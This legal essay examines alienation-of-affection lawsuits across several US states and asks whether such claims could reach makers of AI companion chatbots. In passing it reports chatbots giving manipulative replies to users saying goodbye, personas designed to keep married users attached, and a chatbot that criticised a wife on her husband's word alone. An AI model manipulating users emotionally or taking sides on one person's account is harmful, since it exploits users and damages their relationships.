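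Other plaintiffs have lost with evidence of frequent contact. In *Beavers*, the husband had a log of his wife's calls with a colleague, John McMican, and proof that they had exchanged 98 text messages in one month, but he did not know what they had said. The supreme court held that this could not prove malice. Because the two worked together, he needed signs of something improper, such as "salacious whisperings" or plans to meet in secret. The court discussed an earlier case in which a husband also lost. He had complained that the other man's calls were only partly business and the rest was just "talk, talk, talk, talk, talk". Fish did not know the content of his wife's calls either, but he had evidence of far more calls, as well as the hotel evidence. If the chat history survived, a chatbot user's spouse could show what was said.

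Punitive damages require something worse than ordinary malice. Having sex with someone's wife before the couple separates meets that standard, though spending more and more time with her doesn't. Stetina had to pay punitive damages because he deleted all his text messages with the wife, but not his other conversations, when he learned that Fish might sue.

### How messages from elsewhere gave the court power

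To hear a case, a court needs power over the defendant, called personal jurisdiction. A state's courts have this power over people who are at home in the state, whatever the dispute. They can also have it over an outsider who purposely directed activities at people in the state, if the lawsuit arises out of those activities and hearing it there would be fair. Sinema lives in Arizona, so Ammel had to show that the messages were purposely directed at people in the state where Ammel sued.

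For intentional torts, courts can use the "effects test" from the 1984 Supreme Court case *Calder v. Jones*. Florida reporters had written an allegedly libellous article about an actress who lived and worked in California, and the Court let her sue them in California. The test requires that the defendant committed an intentional tort, that the plaintiff felt the worst of the harm in the state, and that the defendant aimed the conduct at the state.

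Ammel lived in North Carolina, so the place of the harm was easy to establish. The parties disputed whether Sinema had aimed her messages at the state. Sinema argued that Ammel could not prove where Matthew was when Sinema sent seven of the messages, and that she herself had not known where he was. Bragdon reasoned that because messages vanished eight hours after Matthew read them, he must have read any message his wife found on the phone at home within the past eight hours. Bragdon also reasoned that Matthew had probably read it soon after Sinema sent it, because she was his boss and they were becoming intimate. Phone records also showed that he was in North Carolina more than 60% of the time in the year before the separation.

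This inference could be wrong. Matthew's journey from Phoenix on 3 October took about six hours, so he could have read a message before take-off and still had it on his phone when he got home. But Ammel only had to show what was more likely than not.

Bragdon noted that Sinema knew that Matthew lived in North Carolina with his family, and that he was likely to be at home when he was not with her or her staff. He found it implausible that Matthew had left her house before dawn on 3 October without mentioning that he was flying home for his daughter's birthday.

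The less romantic messages counted too, since even a message about a Depeche Mode concert can be part of a courtship. In Bragdon's view, some of the nine messages contributed to the loss of affection by themselves, and together they built up the relationship while Matthew was at home with his family. Some of the most intimate messages known in the case are not among the nine. In June 2024, Sinema wrote that she kept waking in the night and reaching for Matthew's arms. Those messages are evidence of the affair, but they did not connect her with North Carolina because he was in Kansas with his family at the time.

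Finally, Bragdon considered whether it would be fair to make Sinema defend herself there. She works in Washington, a 90-minute flight away, and travels often. The state also has a strong interest in protecting marriages.

Even when North Carolina courts have jurisdiction, they apply the law of the state where the alienating conduct took place, and a jury usually decides where that was. Conduct can count as taking place in North Carolina even if the defendant was never there in person. In *Bassiri v. Pilling* (2023), the Court of Appeals revived a husband's suit against a man who said he had never set foot in the state, according to the North Carolina Divorce Lawyers Blog. Sinema and Matthew met mostly in places that do not allow the claim, so at trial Ammel may need the nine messages again, this time to show that at least one wrongful act happened in North Carolina.

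A chatbot company that sells subscriptions in a state and sends customers there thousands of replies would probably find it harder than Sinema did to deny a connection with that state. Its lawyers could still argue that the software responds to anyone who logs in and so doesn't target any particular state.

### What counts after a couple separates

In North Carolina, a defendant cannot be liable for anything she does after the spouses physically separate if at least one of them means the separation to be permanent. Conduct after the separation can still corroborate evidence of earlier conduct, but only if that evidence amounts to more than "mere conjecture".

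In *Beavers*, David Beavers found in January 2016 that his wife had sent nude pictures to someone listed in her phone as "Bestie". She admitted to an affair with a man from work, whom she called Dustin. The couple separated that December, and in April 2017 she began openly dating McMican. Beavers concluded that McMican had been Bestie. The North Carolina Supreme Court ruled against him because he had no evidence from before the separation that McMican was that man, and a relationship that began afterwards could not substitute for it.

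Ammel has much more evidence from before the separation. She also has later evidence, including a 48-minute call on the day the Ammels separated and the fact that Sinema and Matthew are still together. Bragdon thought the later evidence undermined Sinema's testimony that the relationship had only been about sex, but said he did not need it to reach his decision.

Sinema has since filed an answer to the complaint, in which she denies starting an affair with Matthew while he was married, according to Law360's *Sinema Denies Tryst With Ex-Guard Began During Marriage*, published on 21 September 2026. Her denial is hard to reconcile with her own declaration, which dates their first intimacy to five months before the Ammels separated, unless she means that the marriage had effectively ended by then. There seems to have been no later ruling in the case as of early December 2026.

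## Fitch v. Valentine and Helsel v. Noellsch: keeping or ending the claim

Heather Ammel can sue Kyrsten Sinema only because North Carolina has kept a claim that most states abolished. Judges have argued for decades about whether any state should keep it, and most of their arguments appear in two state supreme court cases. Missouri abolished the claim in *Helsel v. Noellsch* in 2003. Mississippi kept it four years later in *Fitch v. Valentine*, though one of the justices who voted to uphold the award spent most of his opinion arguing that the claim should be abolished.

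### A plumber, his wife and her employer

In 1997 Sandra Valentine, who was married with a young son, began selling property for Jerry Fitch, a married millionaire. Within about a year they were having an affair. According to the Mississippi Supreme Court's *Fitch v. Valentine* (2007), Fitch knew about her family and said in his deposition that he did not care if the affair affected her marriage. Sandra had a daughter in February 1999, and her husband Johnny, a plumber, believed the girl was his. He then began finding cash around the house, a few hundred dollars in one place and over a thousand in another, and Sandra came home with a new Jeep. A friend who had kept the company's books testified that Sandra said Fitch had given her $8,000 for it. The couple separated that August. In September a DNA test showed Johnny was not the girl's father. He offered to raise her as his own if Sandra would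 end the affair, and she refused.

Johnny sued Fitch that December. Fitch at first denied under oath that he had slept with Sandra or was the girl's father, and admitted both only on the day before his deposition. Sandra, who had married Fitch by the time of the trial, testified that she had pursued him. She said that in her mind the marriage had ended in January 1996, when she went to a casino to fetch Johnny and he walked back inside. Johnny denied having a gambling problem and said the marriage had been normal until after the girl's birth. Sandra and Fitch had both lied about the affair before, so the jurors had good reason to doubt them. The jury found unanimously for Johnny.

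The jury awarded Valentine $642,000 in actual damages and $112,500 in punitive damages, a total of $754,500. The jurors did not break down the actual damages. The judge had told them to consider emotional distress and the loss of love, companionship, help, sexual relations, and a shared home and its duties, but not how to put a dollar amount on any of these. He later said that it seemed like a lot of money to him, but that setting the amount was the jury's job.

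In upholding the award, the Mississippi Supreme Court also counted Johnny's loss of his house and of physical custody of his son, though he had given up both himself. He sold Sandra his share of the house so that the boy would have somewhere to live, and left the boy with her to keep him and the girl together. This shows how hard it is to separate what a lover did to a marriage from what the couple settled in their divorce.

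Justice Randolph, writing for the majority, wanted to protect marriage and give the injured spouse a remedy. He thought it would be inconsistent to let a husband recover for lost consortium when a careless driver disables his wife, but not when someone causes the same loss on purpose. The US Supreme Court declined to hear Fitch's appeal (Turley, 2008, *Supreme Court Refuses Case of Cuckolded Husband Who Won $750,000*).

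For a chatbot company, the most important part of the decision may be its requirement that the defendant persuaded, enticed or induced the spouse to leave. Randolph wrote that an affair alone is not enough, but he found enough evidence of inducement in the cash and the Jeep. Justice Easley also wanted to keep the claim, but he dissented because he found no such evidence. He pointed out that Sandra said she had started the affair and that Fitch paid all his staff in cash. Justice Dickinson, who voted with the majority, wrote that it had accurately found no evidence of inducement, when it had found enough.

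People usually open a companion app and start the conversation themselves, much as Sandra said she had started the affair, so a wife suing in Mississippi would probably need to show that the product did something to draw her husband in or keep him there. The manipulative replies to goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues collected are an obvious candidate. Utah's rule is easier on plaintiffs because a defendant there can be liable for merely going along with a married person's advances, if he knows or has reason to know that this will damage the marriage.

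### Missouri's reasons, and a dissent

Katherine and David Helsel divorced in January 2001, and two months later she sued Sivi Noellsch for breaking up the marriage. Noellsch, who later married David, said their romance began only after he filed for divorce, as the Southeast Missourian's *Court considers right to sue for theft of spouse's love* reported. A jury awarded Katherine $75,000. Missouri's supreme court then voted five to two to abolish the claim and overturn the award, according to CBS News' *'Stealing' Love No Crime*.

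Judge Teitelman's majority opinion in the Missouri Supreme Court's *Helsel v. Noellsch* (2003) gave three reasons for ending the claim. First, the claim grew out of a husband's property rights in his wife, and its elements and defences had never changed. Second, modern courts justified it as a way of preserving marriages, but people almost always sue after the marriage is over, often for revenge, and must describe its intimate details in public to win. Third, the court had already abolished criminal conversation, which usually concerned the same affair.

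Judge Benton replied in his dissent that nearly all of this also applied to the consortium claim for a spouse's physical injury. That claim also began as a right for husbands only. Spouses can bring it after a marriage has ended, and it too can expose a couple's sex life, yet the majority did not propose to abolish it. Benton also pointed out that when the court abolished criminal conversation, one of its reasons was that a betrayed spouse could still sue for alienation of affection.

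Benton was probably right about the history. Many respectable legal rules have disreputable origins, and wives have been able to bring this claim for over a century. But his comparison with physical injury overlooks the wife's own choice, which is central when she leaves her husband for her employer and irrelevant when he loses her company because a lorry broke her back.

In 2026 a Missouri legislator proposed reviving the claim with *House Bill No. 1874*, which would let a person sue a third party for alienation of affection and have the court decide the damages.

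### Whether anyone can steal a spouse's love

Dickinson made the argument about choice at length in *Fitch*, writing that affection is not property and that a devoted spouse cannot be stolen. The law nonetheless bars the defendant from arguing that the departing spouse consented. That rule dates from a time when judges thought a wife could not consent to an injury to her husband, because he was her legal superior. ABC News' *Lost Love Lawsuit May Hit High Court* (2007) reported that Sandra also objected that she was not property.

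Defenders of the claim can answer that people are often liable for persuading someone else to break a promise. If a restaurant owner talks a rival's chef into breaking his contract, the rival can sue the owner even though the chef left freely. Marriage is also a promise, and arguably a more important one. But the rival can also sue the chef, whereas no one can sue a spouse for falling out of love. Thomson relied on this difference when New Mexico abolished the claim. The objection is hard to answer, because the outsider pays for the whole loss while the spouse who made and broke the promise pays nothing.

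Deseret News' *Alienated spouses can sue* reports that Utah's supreme court upheld the claim in 1983 and 1991, and that Justice Christine Durham dissented both times. In 1983 she called the claim a holdover from a bygone era. She complained that the majority had rebutted the arguments for abolition one at a time without giving any positive reason to keep the claim. She also objected that the majority had made the claim so difficult to win that hardly anyone would bring it.

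By 1991 Durham had a further argument against the claim. Four years earlier, the court had refused to let spouses recover for lost companionship when a careless stranger injured their husband or wife. Durham thought this refusal undermined alienation of affection too, because the two claims rested on the same premises. She also thought other kinds of lawsuit already covered any legitimate interest. In *Norton v. MacFarlane*, Zimmerman agreed with her on both points, but they lost three votes to two.

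In *Norton v. MacFarlane* (1991), Justice Stewart replied for the Utah Supreme Court's majority that the earlier ruling rested on precedent and an 1898 statute, and did not deny that companionship deserves protection. Durham had dissented from that earlier ruling too, because she believed spouses should have a claim when their partner is physically hurt. She therefore preferred roughly the rules New Mexico has today.

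Stewart also had doubts, writing in 1983 that married people are not usually drawn to a lover like inert iron to a magnet. Thomson quoted that passage in 2026 to help abolish the claim in New Mexico. Utah's legislature has now reached Durham's conclusion. The sponsor of its 2026 act argued that the claim was outdated and treated people like property, according to FOX 13's *2026 Utah legislature on family matters* (2026).

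### Deterrence, blackmail and children

A lawsuit filed after a divorce cannot save that marriage, but it might discourage people from interfering in other marriages. Critics doubt that it has this effect. Dickinson argued that people do not plan affairs with a lawsuit in mind. Borrowing from the Iowa Supreme Court, he added that a spouse who wants an affair will find someone else if the first candidate is scared off. He said there was no evidence that the claim protects marriages, and the majority in *Fitch* cited none.

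Evidence of abuse is also thin. In *Norton*, Stewart thought the danger of blackmail had faded along with the Victorian attitudes that let a mere accusation of adultery ruin someone. He knew of no empirical evidence of abuse in Utah, and he added that the concern about blackmail over adultery doesn't apply when the case is not about adultery. Of the 41 alienation cases that Iowa's supreme court had ever decided, 22 were against members of a spouse's immediate family and involved no affair.

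Stewart was too optimistic about leverage, though. Even without a scandal, a plaintiff can pressure his ex-wife if he can demand her private messages while they are still fighting over the divorce. In the New Mexico case, the wife said her former husband was suing her boyfriend to gain leverage over her while he appealed the divorce ruling.

Dickinson worried most about children, whose parents have to go on dealing with each other. A trial prolongs the parents' quarrel, publicises it, and may require the children to testify. Randolph replied that the affair does the damage and the lawsuit merely follows. That is true of the original injury, but the lawsuit adds a second one, and the children get nothing directly in return. They cannot sue the lover who broke up their parents' marriage, according to the title of Justia's Verdict's *Collateral Damage* (2014).

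The best argument for keeping the claim is that divorce does not compensate a spouse for the loss of the marriage. A man whose wife leaves him may lose his companion, his home life and much of his time with his children. No-fault divorce lets either spouse leave without proving that the other did wrong, and in New Mexico the judge also divides the couple's property without considering fault. Randolph called alienation of affection the only way to recover damages from a third party who helped cause the loss.

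Thomson regarded that gap as deliberate. New Mexico was the first state to adopt no-fault divorce for incompatibility, in 1973, so that courts could avoid asking what went wrong in a marriage, which is the main question in an alienation trial. This argument is persuasive if one sees no-fault divorce as a judgement that nobody should pay for a broken marriage, but less so if one sees it as a truce between the spouses, which need not protect an outsider.

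### Guessing at causes and putting a price on love

Even a sympathetic jury has to work out why a marriage failed. The Iowa Supreme Court, which Dickinson quoted, saw a problem with this because jurors have already heard all about the affair, and disapprove of it, by the time they decide whether the marriage broke down before the affair or because of it.

Utah's court tried to solve this with a stricter test. The defendant's conduct must have outweighed all the other causes combined, including everything both spouses did. The plaintiff must prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than usual. Stewart added that if the defendant abused a position of power for sex, as a doctor might with a patient or a professor with a student, that can help prove causation. The test reduces the risk of blaming an outsider for a marriage that was failing anyway. But it gives juries no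 method for weighing, for example, six years of drinking against six months of an affair, and perhaps no test could.

Awards vary widely. Courthouse News reported a Mississippi case in which a woman won $87,500 for alienation of affection and emotional distress, plus $500 in punitive damages, from someone who later married her ex-husband, and an appeals court upheld the award. Johnny Valentine's award in the same state was more than eight times as large. Neither opinion gives a formula that would explain both amounts, but part of the difference may come from the deception over the child and part from Fitch's fortune, which Johnny's lawyers put at $18.6 million or more.

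In North Carolina, the $1.3 million verdict against the cyclist Wayne Stetina survived an appeal in 2025. Awards there have reached $30 million, according to the North Carolina Divorce Lawyers Blog's *Heart Balm Torts*, although a law firm that takes such cases has some incentive to cite the largest figure. Very few people could pay $30 million, so a verdict of that size against an ordinary defendant would be largely symbolic.

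Courts overturn some awards entirely. Katherine Helsel lost her $75,000 when Missouri abolished the claim. In *Nelson v. Jacobsen* (1983), the Utah Supreme Court kept the claim but reversed a husband's $84,600 judgment against a man who had no lawyer. The husband had won even though the marriage had been turbulent and violent from the start.

Stewart defended such awards in *Norton* by arguing that juries already put a value on the death of a child, which is no easier to price. He thought the wrongdoer should bear the uncertainty when a loss is real but hard to measure. That is a fair reason to accept rough estimates, but a spouse suing over a lost marriage must also persuade the jury that the partner would otherwise have stayed. A parent in a wrongful-death case does not have to show this about the child.

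### Malecek v. Williams: whether the claim is constitutional

Judges in North Carolina have tried to end the claim. The state's Court of Appeals declared it abolished in 1984, but the state's supreme court overruled that decision without discussing the merits, as Anderson recounts. Defendants then argued that the claim violated the US Constitution. A trial judge agreed in 2014, but nobody appealed, so the ruling bound no other court.

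The argument reached an appeals court in a case against Derek Williams, a doctor who in 2015 began a sexual relationship with Amber Malecek, a married nurse at his hospital. Her husband Marc sued him for alienation of affection and criminal conversation. Williams replied that both claims violated his rights to sexual intimacy, free speech and free association. Judge L. Todd Burke dismissed the case in May 2016 without saying which of these rights had persuaded him.

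In *Malecek v. Williams* (2017), the North Carolina Court of Appeals reversed his ruling. Judge Dietz wrote that the two claims were born of misogyny and that divorce lawyers often use them for leverage. But Williams had brought a facial challenge, attacking the claims as a whole and not just their use against him. To defeat it, the husband only had to show that a court could constitutionally apply them in some situations.

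Williams's intimacy argument relied on *Lawrence v. Texas*, the 2003 US Supreme Court decision that struck down a ban on gay sex. Dietz agreed that suing someone over consensual sex burdens a constitutional right. But *Lawrence* made an exception for conduct that injures a person or abuses an institution the law protects, and Dietz thought adultery could do both. He weighed the right against the state's interest in marriage and upheld the claims. He wrote that the claims would have failed under the strictest constitutional test, because the state could protect marriage in ways that restrict liberty less.

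On speech, Dietz used the test from *United States v. O'Brien*, a 1968 case about a man who burned his draft card in protest. Under that test, the government may restrict conduct for reasons unrelated to its message, even if this also limits some expression. Dietz reasoned that the state wants to prevent broken marriages and is not concerned with what the lovers say to each other. As evidence, he noted that a couple's agreement to have an open marriage is a complete defence. If the state were punishing the expression of intimacy outside marriage, their agreement would make no difference.

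This reasoning works well for a doctor who sleeps with a nurse, but much less well for someone who only talks. If a woman's sister spends a year telling her that her husband is selfish and that she should leave him, a jury would have to consider what the sister said and how persuasive it was to decide whether she broke up the marriage. Dietz gave the example of someone who advises a close friend to leave an abusive spouse, and said that applying the claim to such a person might be unconstitutional. *Malecek* therefore leaves open whether a defendant can be liable for speech alone.

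### When the outsider is a product

A company differs from a lover in ways that help a plaintiff. One is that liability is far more likely to deter a company. Sandra and Fitch were unlikely to consult a lawyer before their affair, but a company has lawyers, tests its product before release, and can change how a chatbot responds to millions of married users in one update. A husband might still switch to another app, as the Iowa court said an unfaithful spouse would switch lovers, but he would have fewer alternatives if every company faced the same liability.

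Objections based on liberty and revenge are also somewhat weaker when the defendant is a chatbot company, because a judgment would not penalise anyone for a consensual relationship with another person, as a judgment against a human lover does. Nor would the suit usually set a child's parent against a step-parent, as Johnny Valentine's did once Sandra had married Fitch. Threats to expose adultery would not work against a company, though it may still pay to keep embarrassing chat logs out of the news.

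The departing spouse's choice remains a problem, because a wife whose husband prefers an app to her would be asking the company to pay for his decision. Her best answer is that the company influenced that decision. She may have better evidence of this than Johnny had against Fitch, because she could show how the designers built the product to hold a user's attention. Stewart's remark about doctors and professors might help by analogy if the husband had treated the chatbot as his therapist. But Stewart had in mind people who exploit their position for sex, and a court could easily refuse to extend the idea to software.

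The privacy problem is worse when the claim involves a chatbot instead of a lover. A demand for the chat history could expose a user's health, debts, fears about their children and everything else they typed, which is more than most people have ever told a lover.

The lack of any standard for damages also matters more as the number of possible plaintiffs grows. Suppose a chatbot has ten million married users, and one in ten thousand has a spouse who wins an award the size of Johnny Valentine's. The company would owe about $750 million, based on a thousand separate guesses about why a marriage failed. It could reduce that risk by making the chatbot less manipulative, which would be good. But it could also do so by telling the chatbot never to suggest that anyone leave a marriage, and then even a woman whose husband beats her would get an evasive answer.

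She is in the position of the friend in Dietz's example, and the constitutional objection is strongest in her case. A chatbot cannot have a physical affair, so a claim against its maker would rest almost entirely on words and pictures. Courts have not yet settled whether a chatbot's output counts as protected speech, but if it does, a company could use *Malecek* to argue that its chatbot did no more than an outspoken friend would have done.

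## Schindler v. Ashley Madison: companies and churches as defendants

In 2012, Robert Schindler of Charlotte, North Carolina, sued Eleazar Montemayor, the man his wife had left him for, and Ashley Madison, the website where she had met Montemayor. He blamed both for the end of his 13-year marriage. Ashley Madison caters to married people looking for affairs and used the slogan "Life is short. Have an affair." The suit also named the site's Canadian parent company and accused the defendants of working together to seduce Schindler's wife. According to Insurance Journal, the complaint dated the start of the affair to 2007 and asked for more than $10,000.

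Noel Biderman, who founded the site, replied that it only let people communicate. ABA Journal's *Jilted husband blames attorney-owned website in alienation-of-affection suit* quotes him asking whether a court would also blame a hotel room, the wife's car or the phone company. Schindler's lawyer, Chris Johnson, answered that people also drive cars to school and work, whereas this website promoted affairs.

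The law blog post *Can Dating Websites be Sued for Alienation of Affections?* (2013) drew much the same line, arguing that a court would probably not find malice in an ordinary dating site but might in one that specialises in affairs. It added that such a site would have more money than most lovers, which is also true of large chatbot companies. By Johnson's reasoning, ChatGPT and Gemini resemble the car, because people use them for many purposes, while an app sold as a virtual girlfriend is closer to Ashley Madison. It resembles Ashley Madison only loosely, because unmarried men can want a virtual girlfriend too, whereas Ashley Madison openly sought married customers.

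The case came up for a preliminary hearing in December 2013. Press coverage seems to stop there, and it is unclear how the claim against the company ended.

### Only against a natural person

The rule that would stop a wife in North Carolina from suing a chatbot company also threatened Schindler's case. It is the last of three rules in section 52-13 of the state's statutes, the North Carolina General Assembly's *Procedures in causes of action for alienation of affection and criminal conversation* (2009). The other two are the rule about conduct after a separation and a three-year limit on suing, counted from the defendant's last relevant act.

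The North Carolina General Assembly's *Session Law 2009-400* (2009), which created the section, applies only to claims arising from acts on or after 1 October 2009. According to Global Dating Insights' *Husband Sues AshleyMadison Over Divorce* (2013), Johnson argued that Schindler could still sue the company because the affair had begun two years before that date. His argument is plausible because the website's main contribution was to introduce Montemayor and the wife in 2007, although their relationship went on for years and they eventually married. But the early date also hurt Schindler, because the company could argue that 2012 was too late to sue over a 2007 introduction. No one suing over a chatbot today could use Johnson's argument, since the chatbot would have written everything long after 2009.

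The legislature left little explanation of why it protected companies. The purpose stated in the act's title is to "clarify procedures", and the text gives no reasons. Global Dating Insights, a trade publication, says the change was meant to protect employers, because affairs often begin at work, but it cites no legislator or document. The timing fits that explanation, since a federal court had noted in *Smith v. Lee* in 2007 that North Carolina law was unsettled on whether an employer could be liable for an employee's affair. If legislators meant to protect employers, they protected makers of romantic software by accident. A court would still have to apply that protection, because the words "natural person" leave little room for argument.

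A few months before the act passed, the commentator Maggie Gallagher had suggested nearly the opposite. *Alienation of Affections* (2009), a post on the Volokh Conspiracy law blog, describes her proposal for a new tort of adultery that could include, or even be limited to, businesses that "intentionally and explicitly attempt to profit from acts of adultery". Websites could still have matched up married people, but could not have made adultery part of their advertising. Her tort would have covered Ashley Madison but very few chatbot companies, because an app would have to advertise itself as a way to cheat and a court would have to accept that a person can commit adultery with software.

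A wife in North Carolina might try to avoid the rule by suing the company's chief executive, who is a natural person. She would then have to prove that he personally did something intentional that would probably affect her marriage, even though he had most likely never heard of her husband.

### When an employer pays for an employee's affair

Employers probably faced less risk from these suits than the 2009 act might suggest. An employer is generally liable for an employee's wrongdoing if it authorised the conduct (for example, by telling a salesman to charm a client's wife), if the employee acted within the scope of the job and to further the employer's business, or if the employer ratified the conduct, meaning it found out afterwards and approved. Most office affairs meet none of these conditions, because colleagues who fall in love do so for their own reasons.

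Cases are harder when the job itself creates the intimacy. A minister who sleeps with a woman he is counselling became close to her through his work, even though the sex was no part of it. In Utah, Deseret News reported, Janice Peck sued the state's wildlife division and one of its female agents after her husband, also an agent, left her for that colleague. The two had met on the job while posing as a couple to catch poachers, though their real relationship was presumably outside their duties.

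A company could hardly argue that its chatbot acted for private reasons, because a romantic persona that tells a married man he belongs with her is probably working much as its designers intended. But an employer's vicarious liability depends on a tort committed by an employee, and software cannot commit one. The man's wife would have to show that people at the company had the necessary intent. A designer's instruction to flirt with every user would be something like authorisation, and it would be something like ratification if managers read complaints about broken marriages and changed nothing. No court seems to have applied either idea to a chatbot.

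### A pastor who told a wife not to listen

Spouses have also sued churches. Those cases are more useful for thinking about a chatbot that gives advice, because most involve persuasion rather than an affair. In *Carrieri v. Bush* (Hamilton, 1966), decided by Washington's supreme court, James Carrieri sued a pastor, Arnold Bush, and three elders of a small sect that his wife Inga had joined around 1957. She began spending most of her time with the sect or in its leaders' homes, and she grew cold towards her husband. When he asked Bush to stop collecting her, Bush told her in front of the children that her husband was "full of the devil" and that she should not listen to him. She later tried to leave, but Bush warned her that people who broke their oath died. She stayed, and the couple divorced.

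This account comes only from Carrieri's side, because the trial judge dismissed the case before the defendants presented any evidence. The supreme court sent it back for a trial. Hamilton explained that the plaintiff must show that the defendant took active steps designed to turn one spouse against the other. A jury can infer that intent from the conduct itself, because the law presumes that people intend the natural and probable consequences of what they do.

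Some people may interfere in a marriage if they do so reasonably and in good faith. Hamilton listed parents, near relatives and anyone in a professional or semi-professional relationship with one of the spouses. This protection, called a qualified privilege, also covers religious advice that a family has invited, but it doesn't cover strangers who meddle. An adviser loses it by acting out of ill will, lying, making threats, or giving "reckless recommendations of family separation".

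A more recent North Carolina case suggests why the privilege exists. Alligood (2022), in *Summary Judgment Win in “Heart Balm” Action for Alienation of Affections*, describes a husband who had taken away his wife's car keys. Her pastors and two members of their church referred her to a shelter for abused women, which helped her apply for a protective order, and he had to leave the house. He sued for more than $2 million. His best evidence was an email in which a pastor wrote that the church had been "instrumental in the separation". The court ruled for the pastors and church members without a trial, after their lawyers argued that the referral was privileged and that there was no evidence of malice. Alligood was one of those lawyers, so his description of the husband is not neutral. But if his account is right, the email proved only that the church had helped cause the separation, which is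 not enough when the advice was reasonable.

### A million-dollar verdict against a church

A jury in Idaho went much further than the Washington court. Pauline O'Neil, a Catholic, had five children with her non-Catholic husband Jerry. In 1974 her mother took her to the headquarters of the Fatima Crusade, a breakaway Catholic group. Its members told her that her marriage was invalid in the eyes of God and that she could live with Jerry only as if he were her brother. A priest said it was her duty to leave if she found herself acting as Jerry's wife. According to *O'Neil v. Schuckardt* (Huntley, 1986), Pauline testified that she had wanted to join, could go out whenever she liked, and was terrified of Jerry because he was violent.

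The jury unanimously sided with Jerry, who represented himself. It awarded him $250,000, each child $50,000, and $500,000 in punitive damages. The defendants included the church's corporation as well as its bishop, so jurors were evidently willing to hold an organisation responsible for persuading a wife to leave her marriage. The trial judge set the verdict aside. On appeal, Idaho's supreme court abolished alienation of affection, for many of the reasons Missouri's court later gave.

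Part of the verdict survived because Jerry had also sued for invasion of privacy. Huntley restored the children's awards on that ground and ordered a new trial of Jerry's own privacy claim. The evidence was that church members had hidden the family from him, and that people connected with the church had given the children religious instruction even though the divorce court had forbidden their mother to impose her beliefs on them. In his dissent in *O'Neil v. Schuckardt* (Donaldson, 1986), Chief Justice Donaldson objected that Jerry had not shown any intrusion into the family's seclusion and would also have had to prove malice. The dissent is more convincing here, because invasion of privacy usually means prying into something private, and most of what the church did was keep a father away from his family.

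Still, the children each recovered for a wrong to themselves, which children almost never do when an outsider breaks up their parents' marriage. A family might try the same argument against a chatbot company in a state that has abolished alienation of affection. But it would have trouble showing an intrusion, because a husband who types his wife's secrets into an app has disclosed them himself.

### Religious freedom, and the wrong state

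The Fatima Crusade case depended on how a jury reacted to people who believed they were saving a soul. Religious defendants usually argue that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects the free exercise of religion and free speech, stops courts from judging such conduct. In *Bear v. Reformed Mennonite Church* (O'Brien, 1975), the church had expelled Robert Bear for criticising its teachings and ordered its members to shun him. His wife and children stopped speaking to or touching him. He could not hire workers, borrow money or sell his produce. One of the bishops he sued was his wife's brother, who had allegedly encouraged her to shun him.

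A lower court dismissed the case on First Amendment grounds before hearing any evidence. Pennsylvania's supreme court reversed, because shunning might interfere too much with marriage and family life, which it called matters of "paramount state concern". O'Brien added that the First Amendment might still be a complete defence, so Bear had won only the chance to prove his case. A chatbot company would rely on free speech instead of religion, but the decision at least suggests that a judge might want to see the evidence before accepting a constitutional defence.

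In a Utah lawsuit, the state where the couple lived mattered more than what anyone had said. Jason Williams sued Rulon and Warren Jeffs, leaders of the polygamous Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, and a charitable trust that operated for the church. He said they had told his wife, Suzanne, that she had "no chance of salvation" if she stayed with him, according to Deseret News' *Judge upholds suit vs. polygamist church*. He sought $10 million. Suzanne had married another man in a religious ceremony while she was still legally married to Williams.

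In *Williams v. Jeffs* (2002), the Utah Court of Appeals resolved the alienation claim by asking which state had the closest connection to the dispute, without deciding whether religious leaders could be liable for such advice. The leaders had counselled Suzanne in Utah, but the couple lived just across the border in Colorado City, Arizona. The court held that the injury happens where the marriage is, so Arizona law applied, and Arizona does not allow the claim. Williams also sued for intentional infliction of emotional distress, which requires extreme and outrageous conduct. The court rejected this claim because his suffering was no different from what people normally feel when a relationship fails. He had also conceded that Suzanne decided to divorce him independently of the leaders' advice. A later federal suit for $20 million also failed, according to WWRN's *Judge dismisses alienation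 suit blaming polygamous church for loss of wife*.

This approach could help a Utah wife who sues a California chatbot company, because Utah's test gives most weight to the couple's home. For the same reason, a spouse in Arizona could not use Utah's law by suing in Utah. North Carolina's courts look instead to where the alienating conduct took place, so a company sued there could argue that its conduct happened at its offices or on its servers.

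Spouses in states that have abolished alienation of affection often try to bring the claim under another name. Washington abolished it in 1980. In *Lund v. Caple*, a husband there accused a pastor of having sex with his wife, who had gone to the pastor for counselling. He sued the pastor and the church for outrageous conduct and negligent damage to the marriage. The state's supreme court ruled that a spouse cannot sue for lost consortium if the suit is "essentially a substitute" for alienation of affection. Pennsylvania has also abolished the claim by statute, so a pastor made a similar argument in a case before the Philadelphia Court of Common Pleas. A chatbot company facing a negligence suit over a broken marriage would surely cite decisions like *Lund*.

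### A meeting place, a pastor and a chatbot

Schindler's wife met her lover, Montemayor, through Ashley Madison, but he courted her himself. That is the strongest part of Biderman's defence, and federal law strengthens it by shielding online platforms from many claims over what their users write. A chatbot company can't blame another person in the same way, because its own product generates the messages a married user receives and, in a romantic case, is also the object of that user's affection.

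This makes the company look more like a church whose pastor speaks for it. But Bush knew the Carrieris. He had heard the husband's objections and told Inga to ignore them, so a jury could easily conclude that he meant to divide the couple. Probably nobody at a chatbot company has thought about any particular user's marriage.

The wife could answer with Hamilton's rule that people intend the natural and probable consequences of their acts. Under that rule, a court might find intent if it considered the product as a whole, but would not if it considered only her husband. Suppose a companion app ruins one marriage for every hundred married people who use it. A company with a million married users can be practically certain that it will ruin thousands of marriages, but any one user's marriage will probably survive.

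The company might also claim the privilege of an invited adviser. This claim has some support, because users do ask chatbots for advice, as they would ask a pastor or a therapist. But Hamilton limited the privilege to relatives and people in something like a professional relationship, and a court might treat a chatbot as a stranger. If the privilege did apply, the company would be fairly safe if its chatbot told a woman how to reach a shelter after her husband took her car keys. The chatbot in Dupré's recording would be harder to defend, because it criticised the wife's behaviour on her spouse's word alone while she was sitting in the car.

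## A constructed case: a wife sues the maker of her husband's companion app

As of early December 2026, no spouse appears to have sued an AI company for alienation of affection, but LegalMatch's *AI’s Impact on Divorce Law*, a post on a legal referral site, calls such suits "a logical progression" from the ones over teenagers' suicides. Legal scholars have mostly concentrated on harm to the users themselves. Browning's *Stealing Hearts, and Data* (2026) mainly covers privacy and dangerous attachments. Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law* identifies several new questions for family courts, such as whether a parent who leaves a small child alone with a companion for hours is neglecting the child, but it does not include a spouse's claim against the company. Gordon-Tapiero's *A Liability Framework for AI Companions* proposes product liability.

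The case that follows is therefore invented. Karen and Dale Pruitt do not exist, and neither do the company and its app.

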